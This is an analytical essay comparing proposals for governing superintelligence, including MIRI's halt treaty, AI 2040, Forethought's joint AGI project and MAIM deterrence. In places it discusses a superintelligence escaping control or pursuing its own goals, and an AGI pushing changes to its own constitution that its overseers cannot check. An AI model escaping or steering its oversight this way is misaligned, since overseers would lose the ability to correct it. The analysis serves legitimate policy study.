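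Deciding when to end the halt may be the largest judgment the agreement requires. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions: years of successful alignment research, expert agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious project under worldwide monitoring. They add that leaders may also want answers to unemployment and the concentration of power. These suggestions appear in the team's explanation of the plan, but the articles that would bind governments contain no test for ending the halt.

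The draft also doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. The team calls a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, but governments that agree with that could still disagree about 1%. Suppose the risk begins at 10% and research halves it every five years. Even if two governments accepted all the same evidence, one that tolerated a 1% risk would be ready to lift the halt after about 17 years, and one that required 0.1% after about 33. Both must consent, so the halt would last until the more cautious government was ready, unless the other withdrew.

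The Council would decide how long the world waits to build superintelligence, and for which reasons. Billions of people would live with that choice, and most of their governments would have no vote on it. The Council would still be much less powerful than a singleton, because the United States and China would not decide what everyone should value or how countries should spend their money. An independent scientific panel could advise on the size of the risk, while a wider group of states voted on how much risk to accept.

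### The authors' claim about authoritarian risk

Scher and colleagues admit that centralising computers, monitoring training and tracking researchers could help an authoritarian government. They claim the present path is far worse, because a private company would probably build superintelligence with little public oversight. If its makers could control it, one to ten people might command the most powerful technology in history.

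That danger depends on whether anyone could control the system. If the first superintelligence has an 80% chance of escaping control, and its owners have an even chance of ruling permanently if it does not escape, the chance that they rule permanently is 10%. If escape is 95% likely, that chance falls to 2.5%. MIRI's researchers think that people will more likely fail to control superintelligence than succeed, which makes the danger they cite here less likely. Their main argument for a halt still holds, since extinction would be at least as bad. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that weaker AI could also help someone seize power. A halt would leave existing models available for that purpose.

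The team suggests that controls shared between countries, narrow powers and openness would limit abuse. The draft backs some of these safeguards with specific rules. It protects whistleblowers from dismissal and prosecution, cancels secrecy contracts that would silence them, and requires members to offer them asylum. Its inspectors must log their access to training data and may not take the data away. A state that carries out a Protective Action may not annex territory or use the action to overthrow a government.

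The Technical Body must keep secrets from outsiders, but it may not "filter or withhold" anything from the United States or China. Reports on researchers should leave out as much sensitive information as possible, yet the draft gives researchers no right to see or correct what inspectors record about them. Each country would set its own penalties for forbidden research. An American researcher could challenge a penalty in court on free speech grounds, but a Chinese researcher would have much less chance of stopping the government. A person wrongly suspected would have no international reviewer to turn to, just as Yassin Kadi had none before 2009.

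The withdrawal terms are stricter than those of the nuclear treaty. A state would have to give 12 months' notice and use that time to remove or disable its large AI clusters and chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues want to stop a country from building up its technology as a member and then leaving with it, as North Korea did. A state that left would still be subject to Protective Actions if it tried to build superintelligence. These terms would deter cheating, but they would also weaken withdrawal as the usual remedy for a state that thinks the leaders have abused their power. The two leaders could amend any article without the other members' consent, and a state that objected could leave only by giving up its large AI clusters and chip-making equipment.

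The United States and China would have the most power over the agreement and would also be the hardest to hold to it. In practice, they would have more freedom to leave than other members, because nobody could easily force either of them to surrender its data centres.

The agreement has no end date. A review conference would meet every three years, but the Council would not have to follow its advice. Both powers would have to act to end the halt, so either could prolong it by doing nothing. If the halt instead expired after ten years unless a broad vote renewed it, doing nothing would end it. Scher and colleagues would object that alignment might take decades, and that a fixed date would give competitors a time to prepare for. That objection would be partly met if renewal required publishing the remaining dangers as well as winning the vote, and if chip monitoring continued after a failed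 vote.

On balance, the text supports a narrower claim than its authors make. A halt on these terms would postpone the power that superintelligence might give a handful of people, and it would leave states with their own armies and courts. It would also give two governments new information about everyone else's computers and researchers, and others would have few ways to restrain how they use it. Whether the halt reduces the total risk of tyranny depends heavily on how those two governments behave.

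### What 2026 has done to the assumptions

The draft is based on an estimate of AI capabilities in mid-2025. If the training compute needed for a given capability has since fallen by two-thirds each year, a model trained at the 10^24 FLOP ceiling in November 2026 could match one that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in August 2025, roughly the scale of DeepSeek-R1. The draft could therefore allow a model as capable as one it was meant to forbid.

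To preserve the original margin, the coalition would have to lower the ceiling to about a quarter of its proposed level and reduce the largest unmonitored cluster from 16 H100s to about four. On the same trend, the cluster limit would reach a single chip early in 2028. The trend is an average and might slow, but if it continues, a longer delay would require lower limits. Scher and colleagues propose reaching the agreement in stages, beginning with joint declarations and exchanges of information. The United States and the Soviet Union took nine years to negotiate the first START treaty on nuclear missiles. If an AI agreement took as long, the coalition might have to monitor machines that millions of people own.

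AI may also take over some of the research that the draft would restrict. Scher and colleagues note that some major technology companies were already claiming in 2025 that AI wrote a substantial fraction of their code. But they judged that the models available in August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to substantially advance the creation of superintelligence, so they could concentrate on the training of new models and worry less about the use of existing ones.

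The draft agreement discusses what would follow if existing models could automate much of AI research. A halt would then have to control how people use models as well as what they train. An inspector who finds a chip running a model would need to know whether someone is using it to improve an algorithm. Reading users' requests would expose private conversations, while restricting access to the strongest models would create a privileged group of users. The coalition could instead shut those models down, but that would give up benefits the draft was meant to preserve.

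The tyranny argument from the earlier debate therefore becomes stronger the later the halt starts. In 2025, a coalition could have concentrated on large data centres and a limited group of researchers, but once AI can do most research, it may need to watch ordinary users too. That progress also strengthens the case for acting soon, because AI that improves AI could leave less time to respond to a breach.

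### A slower race with tracked chips

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, has proposed a less restrictive scheme. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the United States and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow its development until the world is ready.

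Under the plan, as summarized in *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the two governments would track 98.5% of AI chips through audited sites. The verification technology would take one to two years to develop and would not require the governments to trust each other. AI would advance rapidly in the early 2030s. In the mid-2030s, developers would pause at models as capable as human geniuses while researchers worked on alignment, then deploy millions of them. The plan assumes that the governments have about ten years before someone could build up enough computing power outside the verification system.

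Leaving 1.5% of chips untracked would be far too lax for MIRI's ban. If the world had ten million H100-equivalents, 150,000 would be untracked, and together they could perform more than 10^24 FLOP in under two hours. But a secret project that gathered all of them would have only about one chip for every 66 in the monitored system. That may be tolerable if the aim is to keep secret projects well behind the open ones. It would be less reassuring during the pause, when a secret project could catch up because the open ones had stopped.

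MIRI would also forbid people to publish research that could lead to superintelligence, whereas in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, humanity makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Openness would make it harder for a small group to keep the best AI to itself, and would let outsiders examine the work that officials claim is safe. But a secret project could also use everything the open ones had learned. To deter violations, *AI 2040* relies partly on what it calls mutually assured compute destruction, the threat that either side would lose its computers if it broke the deal.

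The scheme would require less control over researchers than MIRI's does, but it would still involve the main value judgments. Someone would have to decide that AI should pause at the level of a human genius, when the pause should end, and whether the world was ready in 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers", and his plan accepts far more AI progress than MIRI's does in order to get a deal that governments might sign. If MIRI's researchers are right about how dangerous that progress is, the easier deal would leave in place much of the risk that a halt is meant to remove.

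## A joint government project to build the first AGI

*AI 2040* would slow many developers down together. Another way to end a race is to merge the competing developers into one project. The Multinational AGI Consortium, an early version of this idea proposed in 2023, would have been the only organisation allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would have banned everyone else from trying, much as the Baruch Plan would have done for atomic explosives. The proposal left open how governments might agree on such a ban.

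In January 2026, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published a fuller design, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, which includes a draft treaty. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar explain that the details matter because the first project to build AGI might become a world government even if nobody intended it to. Both papers are tentative. MacAskill and Hadshar claim only that this possibility makes certain safeguards more desirable, and they leave open whether the safeguards are desirable overall.

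### How a project could become a government

Their argument has three steps:

1. The project decides what its AGI is aligned to. Someone has to write the AI's "constitution" or "model spec", the document that says which goals and rules it should follow. The obvious arrangement is for the project's board to settle unclear cases and approve any changes. The board would then control the AGI and the systems that the AGI goes on to build.
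2. AGI takes over AI research and quickly produces superintelligence. Unless others act in time, the project gains a decisive strategic advantage. It might automate over 99% of the economy, build an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed, and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence.
3. The board now determines what happens to everyone else. It could give its power away, for instance by publishing the model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that others would need to run it. But that would be the board's choice.

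Each step needs conditions that may not hold.

| Step | What it requires | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| The board controls the AGI | Researchers know how to align it | The AGI pursues goals of its own |
| The project gains a decisive advantage | AI progress is fast, lasts long and needs little from outsiders | Shortages of chips or energy, or rivals close behind |
| The project becomes a world government | Nobody checks it in time | A government takes over a company's project, or foreign states threaten war or withhold chip-making equipment |

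MacAskill and Hadshar say that nobody knows how fast, sustained and concentrated such progress would be, but that present evidence cannot rule out extremes in all three. Someone who gave the steps chances of 60%, 30% and 50%, each assuming the one before, would put the whole scenario at 9%, which is unlikely but high enough to matter when a government writes the project's charter.

The type of organisation that builds the first AGI also affects how likely it is to end up ruling the world. A private company is the least likely to, because its own government can watch it and seize control. Only foreign states could check a national government's project. A joint project would have even fewer opponents, since its members would include the makers of essential chip equipment and several of the states that might otherwise have resisted it.

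Merging the competing projects could therefore make a world government more likely, but make that government less likely to be run by one person. If a merger doubled the chance of a world government from 10% to 20%, it would still reduce the risk of a global autocracy if it more than halved the chance that such a government would be autocratic. The case for merging depends on how much the charter would reduce that second chance.

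The charter would also have to say who chooses the AI's values. The board would have to decide whose orders the AI obeys, what it refuses to do, and whether it would help a member government break up a protest. An inspectorate that enforces a ceiling on training runs can leave most questions of this kind to others. Forethought's draft treaty counts limits on the AI's constitution as a major decision. It gives one example, that the AI should not be loyal to any single country or person, and the board would choose the other limits.

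### The proposed charter

The draft treaty would create an organisation called "Intelsat for AGI", after an international satellite organisation of the 1960s. Its nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip supply. Other countries could join later by buying shares. The project would pay one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the AI. Members would need the project's approval for any training run above 10^27 FLOP, a ceiling 1,000 times as high as the one in MIRI's draft.

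| Function | Who would carry it out |
|---|---|
| Setting the limit | The board, apparently by a simple majority of votes |
| Checking | The project oversees its members' large training runs, but the draft names no inspectors for other countries |
| Judging | The board decides by a two-thirds vote whether an outside country is "in good standing" |
| Punishing | Members end AI-related trade with countries that are not in good standing |
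| Changing or ending the rule | Two-thirds of the votes can amend the treaty, and members must agree a permanent one by a set date |
| Calling the body to account | Founding members can use their votes and technical controls, but outsiders have no formal power |

One board would set the limit, oversee members' large training runs, judge outside countries, vote on changes to the treaty and direct the development of the AI. It would hold more concentrated power than any of the historical bodies examined so far, and would resemble the authority Baruch proposed more than the IAEA.

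MacAskill and Hadshar prefer a government-led project to a private one because companies' rules were not designed to handle political power. An AGI built by a company might obey its chief executive or a few large shareholders. They also expect that if a company got close to AGI, its government would intervene anyway, but in haste and without allies. However, Forethought's *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, as posted on LessWrong, concedes in a footnote that governments have fewer checks on them than companies do. The case for a government project therefore depends on involving several governments that can restrain one another.

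### Could the other founders restrain the United States?

A second footnote gives Forethought's reason for including several governments. Suppose a democratic country has a 20% chance at any one time of having a leader who would try to make the project autocratic. If n governments would have to cooperate for the attempt to succeed, the chance that they all have such a leader at once is 0.2^n, which is 0.16% for four governments.

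But n is the number of governments that would have to agree, which can be much smaller than the number of members. Under the proposal, the United States would own 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, and later members and companies could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would be allocated by shares, and most decisions would need only a simple majority, so n would usually be one.

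The summary of the proposal has a stricter rule for major decisions, such as changing the AI's constitution or releasing a model. These would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The draft treaty omits the requirement for founders' agreement, and the two-thirds vote alone might not restrain the United States. Shares owned by companies carry no votes, and apparently neither do those reserved for countries outside the project. If companies bought 12 of the 23 points on sale, the United States would have two-thirds of the eligible votes and could amend the treaty by itself. If the treaty instead required two-thirds of all shares, the United States would need almost 15 more points, about as many as the other founders have together. A final treaty would need to specify how the two-thirds is counted and restore the requirement for founders' agreement.

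The 0.2^n model also assumes that governments turn authoritarian independently. But a war or a wave of terrorism might push all of them in the same direction. If there is a 5% chance that this happens, the chance that four governments all support autocracy rises from 0.16% to about 5.2%, and adding more members could not bring it below 5%.

Because votes might not stop a government that seized the data centres, Forethought adds technical controls. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. Engineers would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the nine founding countries, so that decrypting them would require six of the nine to cooperate.

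Split keys protect a stored model well, but using it requires decrypting it. Unless special hardware prevented copying, an American data centre running the AGI could keep a usable copy after the other founders withdrew their consent. A kill switch works only if the host country cannot disconnect it first. Forethought does not specify whether one government could use the switch alone. If so, any founder could halt the project during a trade dispute, but if several had to act together, they might be too slow. These controls would make a takeover harder to carry out secretly, which is useful while the other founders can still respond.

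### Why only democracies?

MacAskill and Hadshar want a coalition of democracies, rather than all countries, to run the project. Their most practical reason is that the United States would not give up enough power for a global democracy. Pushing for one might leave the United States to build AGI alone, and a US-only project would represent far fewer people.

They also argue that the gain from including everyone would be small. They value diverse moral views among those in charge because diversity makes it more likely that at least some of them think carefully about ethics. Going from one ruler to representing a hundred million people multiplies the number represented by a hundred million, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion multiplies it by only about ten.

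The nine founders have roughly 760 million people, so the arithmetic is right. But counting in orders of magnitude treats every tenfold increase as equally important. On that scale, replacing a dictator with a committee of ten is as great an improvement as extending representation from 800 million people to the whole world. If we count individual people instead, moving from a dictator to the coalition adds about 760 million people, and moving from the coalition to a global democracy adds over seven billion, about ten times as many.

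Which scale is better depends on what representation is for. If the purpose is to include at least one person who holds each moral view, adding more people soon makes little difference. A random group of 460 people has a 99% chance of including someone with a view that 1% of humanity holds. But the coalition would not be a random group. None of the founding countries is in Africa or Latin America, and none has a Muslim majority, so some common views might be almost absent. If the purpose is to let people protect themselves from those in power, each person left out is a separate loss. So although the orders-of-magnitude argument is strong against dictatorship, it only weakly supports excluding most of the world.

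Their third reason is that a global democracy might turn authoritarian. They cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country. In eight countries likely to join the project, only 31% thought so.

The figures appear to come from the survey behind Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024), which covered the same countries and asked the same question. The 64% does not appear there. Pew's median across the 24 countries is 31%, and the national figures range from 8% in Sweden to 85% in India. MacAskill and Hadshar may have weighted the countries by population. If so, India would account for more than half of the 64%, because it has about two-fifths of the people in the 24 countries.

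Weighting by population suits a world where each person has one vote, but it makes the figure depend heavily on how Indians understood one question. People could also support more than one system, and most saw representative democracy as a good way to govern. When Pew Research Center asked people what would improve their democracy, no more than about 1% in any country proposed replacing it with a nondemocratic system. The survey is some evidence that a global electorate would tolerate a strong leader more readily, but not of how people would vote on a world body whose strong leader might be a foreigner.

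A club of democracies also has to consider what happens if a member stops being democratic. The draft treaty lets members reject an applicant, but it has no procedure for expelling a founder or reducing its votes.

### Fixed votes and growing populations

MacAskill and Hadshar would fix each country's share of the votes because AGI could let a country add citizens quickly. A government might grant citizenship to digital minds, or use artificial wombs to produce children and robots to raise them. If each citizen had a vote, the fastest-growing country could take over.

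Suppose three countries begin with votes in proportion to their populations. The table compares two futures. In one, country C creates 200 million digital citizens. In the other, populations change over fifty years through ordinary births, deaths and migration.

| | At the start | C adds digital citizens | Fifty ordinary years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population of A, B and C (millions) | 60, 30, 10 | 60, 30, 210 | 40, 30, 80 |
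| Votes if each citizen has one (%) | 60, 30, 10 | 20, 10, 70 | 27, 20, 53 |
| Votes if shares are fixed (%) | 60, 30, 10 | 60, 30, 10 | 60, 30, 10 |

Fixed shares stop C from gaining a two-thirds majority by manufacturing voters. But after fifty years of ordinary population change, A has 60% of the votes with 27% of the people, and each citizen of A has 12 times the voting power of a citizen of C. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge this tension. One compromise would be to recount populations every ten years and cap the rise in any country's share of the votes at five percentage points per recount. C would then need over a century to go from 10% of the votes to two-thirds.

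Voting power would also be unequal among the founding countries. MacAskill and Hadshar object to giving each country one vote because about a hundred small countries would have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. But under the share system, an American would have about four times as much voting power as the average citizen of the other founding countries. Forethought defends the United States' 52% share as politically realistic, since the country leads in AI and would probably dominate it otherwise.

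### What outsiders would receive

Countries that joined neither the project nor the race would get cheap access to some of its AI, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. They would also receive the reserved 10% of the shares, with half split equally among them and half split in proportion to population. If nearly every country qualified, India would own about 1% of all the shares.

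One per cent of a much larger world economy could still make India far richer, and gains like that may be enough to keep many governments from obstructing the project. MacAskill and Hadshar worry that excluded countries would otherwise steal the model weights, neglect safety to catch up, or attack.

The promise about sovereignty is harder to secure. Before AGI exists, non-members can withhold minerals, markets or talented researchers from members who break their word. If the project gains a decisive strategic advantage, non-members lose that leverage just as they come to depend on the promise. The founders' kill switches might help, but only if some founders were willing to stop their own project to protect a non-member. Giving several non-members parts of the encryption key would make the promise more credible, though the founders would be reluctant to let other countries block their access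 to the AI.

### The satellite precedent

Forethought's main precedent for an interim charter is Intelsat, the international satellite communications organization. In 1961 the US government committed to building a worldwide satellite communications system. The United States had the technology to build one by itself, but according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), it wanted to win influence in poorer countries during the Cold War and needed foreign governments to build or permit ground stations. It negotiated with Western Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia, and left out the United Nations partly because it feared Soviet delay. The countries reached an interim agreement in August 1964, two years after Congress passed the law that started the project.

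The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966) gave the American company COMSAT 61% of the votes. Each new member reduced the existing members' shares proportionally, but newcomers could take no more than 17% in total, so the American share could not fall below about 50.6%. Fourteen kinds of important decision also required votes worth 12.5 percentage points from other members. For some of these, 8.5 points were enough after a delay of 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 points between them, so if they sided with the United States, the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them.

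In return for this control, the United States promised to negotiate a permanent agreement later. Negotiators on both sides expected the American lead in technology to shrink, and according to Forethought, the Americans tried to make the interim terms last as long as possible. The parties aimed to replace these terms by 1 January 1970, but they stayed in force until the permanent agreement took effect on 12 February 1973.

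The permanent agreement, reproduced in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), limited each board member to 40% of the votes, however much its country used the system. It also created an assembly in which each state had one vote. Substantive board decisions normally needed two-thirds of the votes, so a member with 40% could still block most proposals. But a decision could also pass if all but three board members supported it, regardless of how many votes they had. Intelsat later took over management of the satellites from COMSAT.

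The United States could have prevented this, because the new agreement needed ratification by states with two-thirds of the interim votes and the United States alone had more than half. It gave up its majority anyway, so the precedent shows that a dominant country will sometimes let an interim arrangement end. The United States had already made the early choices it cared about most, including the type of satellite, and its bargaining position was getting weaker.

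### When an interim board would prefer to stay

Under Forethought's draft, members would have to agree on a permanent charter within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The delay is sensible because nobody knows how to design a good government for a world with superintelligence, and people might do better after more thought and with AI's help.

However, the American lead in satellites was expected to shrink, whereas an AGI project might become stronger during its interim term. If AGI produced a decisive advantage within one year, the board could have four years of power that no one could challenge before the deadline. The other members would be asking the United States to give up far more than a majority on a satellite committee, and would have far less to offer in return. Forethought accepts that the United States may be less willing to bargain away its later influence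 if its dominance is growing.

In the Roman republic, the Senate could appoint a dictator for up to six months in an emergency. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis within 16 days and resigned. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that the arrangement worked because the dictator's advantage over others was limited and his community could punish him if he stayed on. Where these conditions weaken, emergency powers tend to expand and outlast the emergency. An AGI board that no outsider could punish would meet neither condition.

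The draft treaty also has no rule for what happens if the talks fail. If the interim terms continued, as Intelsat's did, the United States could keep its 52% by refusing every alternative. The treaty could instead cut the US share to 40% at the deadline, or bar the project from training or deploying new models until members agreed on a permanent charter. Either default would give the government with the most to lose from it a reason to negotiate. The other founders would still need working kill switches or some other way to enforce the deadline.

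### China and the loss of outside checks

The proposal would bring American companies and allied governments into one project, but these are not the rivals the United States most fears. Forethought lists China's likely absence, and the racing or conflict that might follow, among the plan's drawbacks. It assumes the United States would refuse to accept China as a founder, though China could buy shares later. Taiwan would not be a founder either, to make Chinese membership more likely.

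China would have little reason to trust an organisation with an American majority that wanted to build superintelligence first. The project would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times as large as companies would otherwise attempt. Forethought accepts that this would make AGI arrive sooner, but thinks the extra lead would be worth it because it would let the project pause for a few months at dangerous moments. China would see the same lead as a reason to speed up, steal the model weights or prepare an attack. Members would also stop selling AI technology to China if it kept training frontier models, which would slow China down but confirm its fears.

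Selling China all 23% of the shares on sale would create a different problem, because China would then have more votes than the eight smaller founders together. Without the separate rule about founders, the United States and China could amend the treaty on their own, much like the two-member council in MIRI's November draft. MacAskill and Hadshar are reluctant to give authoritarian countries much formal power, so a project that followed their advice would probably not end the most dangerous race.

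A single project would also remove the checks that come from having several developers. A researcher who thinks a company is reckless can now move to a competitor, and outside laboratories can test a company's claims against their own systems. If the joint project made a serious mistake in alignment, nobody else would have an equally capable AI to help find it. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends against centralised development and exclusive access, and its recommendations apply directly here. Intelsat eventually faced competition from regional satellites and undersea cables, which its members were free to use, but members of the AGI project would promise not to train competing models.

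Forethought prefers the joint project only tentatively. One of its main reservations is that the project would concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would. The case for the joint project seems strongest when the alternative is an American government project with no foreign partners, because even imperfect vetoes would be better than none. Its advantage is much less clear if several regulated companies would otherwise stay close enough to keep one another in check.

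### A board less capable than its AI

Every safeguard in the charter assumes that the member governments understand what they are voting on. One reader objected in a LessWrong comment that any AGI, even an aligned one, would lead to rule by AI. He thought people would truly remain in charge only if the AGI gave them the means to prevent another and then deleted itself. His objection overlooks systems that people might be able to keep and still control, but the board could come to depend on advice from the AGI that it had no way to check.

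Rost examines a related case in which a superintelligent AI itself has a limited role in government, such as checking compliance with a treaty. He assumes favourable terms: the AI tries to carry out its mandate, people can legally override it, and they must periodically renew its authority. He then applies six conditions, and the arrangement is inadequate if it fails any one of them.

| Condition | What it asks | Result |
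|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for a decision? | Fails, and would need new political theory |
| Accountability | Can overseers see what the AI does, demand reasons and impose consequences? | Depends partly on better tools for understanding AI |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Depends on unsolved technical problems |
| Non-domination | Can people contest its decisions effectively enough that it cannot interfere with them at will? | Fails, and would need new political theory |
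| Subsidiarity | Does it do only what lower levels of government cannot? | Fails, but better institutions might help |
| Resilience | Can the wider system cope if it breaks down? | Fails, but better institutions might help |

Subsidiarity fails because there would always be a case for giving a more capable AI more work. Legislatures would give it extra tasks after it did well, a crisis would justify exceeding its mandate, and the boundaries between policy areas are already vague. Resilience fails because everything depends on one system. Independent review of the AI's mandate could help with subsidiarity, and several AI systems that check one another could help with resilience.

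The failures of legitimacy and non-domination come from the gap in ability itself. Rost compares the AI with a central bank. Legislators may struggle to follow a central bank's reasoning, but they can see whether inflation is on target, question its governor and appoint someone else, so the other checks still work when one is weak. When overseers cannot assess an AI's performance at all, several checks fail at once, because they cannot judge its reasons or tell when to contest or punish it.

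Rost considers the objection that he guaranteed this result by applying democratic standards to an AI he had defined as beyond human understanding. He replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions. This is true but only partly answers the objection, because his conclusion about legitimacy depends on the AI's reasoning being impossible for people to follow. He agrees that legitimacy becomes a technical problem if the reasoning is only hidden and researchers learn to translate it into terms people can check.

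His test case excludes world government, and in Forethought's plan people would keep formal authority. His conclusions therefore apply to the joint project only to the extent that the board relies on its AI. Suppose the AI recommends a change to its own constitution and supports it with a 10,000-page technical argument. Separate vetoes for nine governments add little protection if all nine rely on the same AI to check the argument.

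It would be safer to have separate teams build several AI systems, and to let the board delegate only decisions whose results people can measure for themselves. Forethought's draft would allow the project to hire more than one company but would not require it.

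## Rival states that deter each other and share a body for computing power

Rival states might restrain one another without a joint project or any authority above them, if each was able and willing to stop the others' AI projects. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang set out this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect each superpower to threaten to disable any rival's project to build an AI system that could dominate it. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

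A 2026 proposal, the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, keeps these threats but adds an international body that would control most of the computing power used for the most advanced AI.

### Stopping a project before it succeeds

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the logic of that standoff as a threshold. A state gains from striking first only if success is worth more to it than

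V* = [I + (1 − π)D] / π.

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is a loss the attacker suffers either way. Suppose D is 100 and I is 1. With an even chance of success, a strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds 102. With a 1% chance, the prize must exceed 10,000, so arsenals that can survive an attack make a first strike pointless.

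According to the same paper, an AGI race has no equivalent safeguard. A state that built an AGI it could control would dominate its rival in every field, and the rival could no longer retaliate. If the state lost control of the AGI, its rival would suffer too.

A threatened state therefore has to act before the project succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept this and compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Deterrence then works only if the threatened state can detect a bid for dominance in time. Hendrycks and Khoja think the most likely route to dominance is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement, and that this would take months or years to produce superintelligence. The data centres involved would be very hard to hide.

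The threat must also be credible: the state must be able to disrupt the project, and its rival must believe that it will. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that AI projects are now vulnerable to disruption and that protecting them would take time and money that developers would rather spend on competing.

Finally, the early steps should be reversible. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to agree on an escalation ladder, a series of measures that starts mild and becomes more severe if the rival continues. A rival can back down from a temporary disruption much more easily than from an attack that has killed people. It also needs to know that the disruption will end if it complies.

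The comparison with Iran is only partly encouraging, because the strikes there also left inspectors unable to monitor the uranium. And Iran had no nuclear weapons to threaten its attackers with, whereas the United States and China both have them.

### Red lines and false alarms

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists seven conditions for successful deterrence and finds problems with all of them. Hendrycks and Khoja later answered many of these criticisms.

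| Condition | Doubt | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can gain dominance without crossing the red line | Ordinary progress in programming also advances AI research | The red line is a huge fleet of AIs doing research autonomously |
| Rivals can monitor the line | Even developers struggle to predict what a new model can do | Inspections and other transparency measures can supplement spying |
| States can communicate the line clearly | Progress comes in small steps, none of which obviously crosses it | Ambiguity can deter, and continuing talks can clarify the line |
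| The threatening state is able to act | Sabotage would delay a project but probably not stop it | Delay and extra costs are useful |
| It is willing to act | Open attacks risk a wider war | Small steps can demonstrate resolve |
| The cost exceeds the gain | World dominance may be worth almost any delay | A state that expected a strong response would not race at all costs |
| The rival weighs costs and benefits | Fear or ambition may make its leaders reckless | An explicit ladder reduces miscalculation |

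The replies about red lines are only partly convincing. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that laws often rely on vague words such as "reasonable" and still constrain people. But courts apply those laws and gradually settle what the words mean, whereas under MAIM the state that feels threatened decides whether its rival has crossed the line and then carries out the punishment.

One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) thought that the more concrete a red line is, the less it relates to the risk of an intelligence explosion. Another called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Taken literally, a ban on AI that improves AI might cover software that makes other programs run faster.

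AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that a state might miss a real bid for dominance, or sabotage a normal project that it mistook for one. Suppose that five of every hundred large AI projects are real bids. If intelligence services recognise 80% of those and mistake 10% of the other projects for bids, they will raise four correct alarms and between nine and ten false ones, so about 70% of their alarms will be false. Inspections could reduce both errors, but MIRI points to a circular problem. Supporters of MAIM expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspections, yet without inspections a state may not know when to carry out the threat.

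Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, and talks about red lines could reduce the danger. But a government that has publicly promised to respond may find it harder to ignore an alarm that could be false.

### Why a rival might race anyway

Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, that a state is about as badly off halting a project as having it sabotaged, since it loses the project either way. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, each attempt to build it uses resources worth 5, and sabotage defeats nine attempts in ten. Trying is then worth an average of 100 × 0.1 − 5 = 5, while stopping is worth nothing. Sabotage would have to defeat more than 95% of attempts to deter the state. If stopping instead earned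 it a share in slower, joint development worth 20, it would do better to stop.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race. Such a state would have to spend money protecting its project, and might choose less alarming methods to avoid a response. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly predicts that deterrence would slow AI without permanently halting it. It also warns that if developers protected their projects well against milder sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable.

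The threats may not be believable. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that the United States could deter a Chinese attack on its AI projects by threatening severe retaliation. China's leaders might then prefer risking American dominance to risking nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that superintelligence would necessarily bring dominance, since China might stay close behind or keep a nuclear force that AI could not disable.

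Delaney, one of the two, later estimated the probability of each main step in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that China will take action that delays American AI by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60% chance that the United States will back down. The whole sequence therefore has about a 25% chance. His figures also imply a 17% chance that China acts and the United States refuses to back down, the outcome in which a major war seems most likely.

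Even a successful MAIM standoff might not be worth the risk of nuclear war. Delaney notes that this depends on how bad such a war would be, how much the extra time would help with alignment, and how one values a future shared with China.

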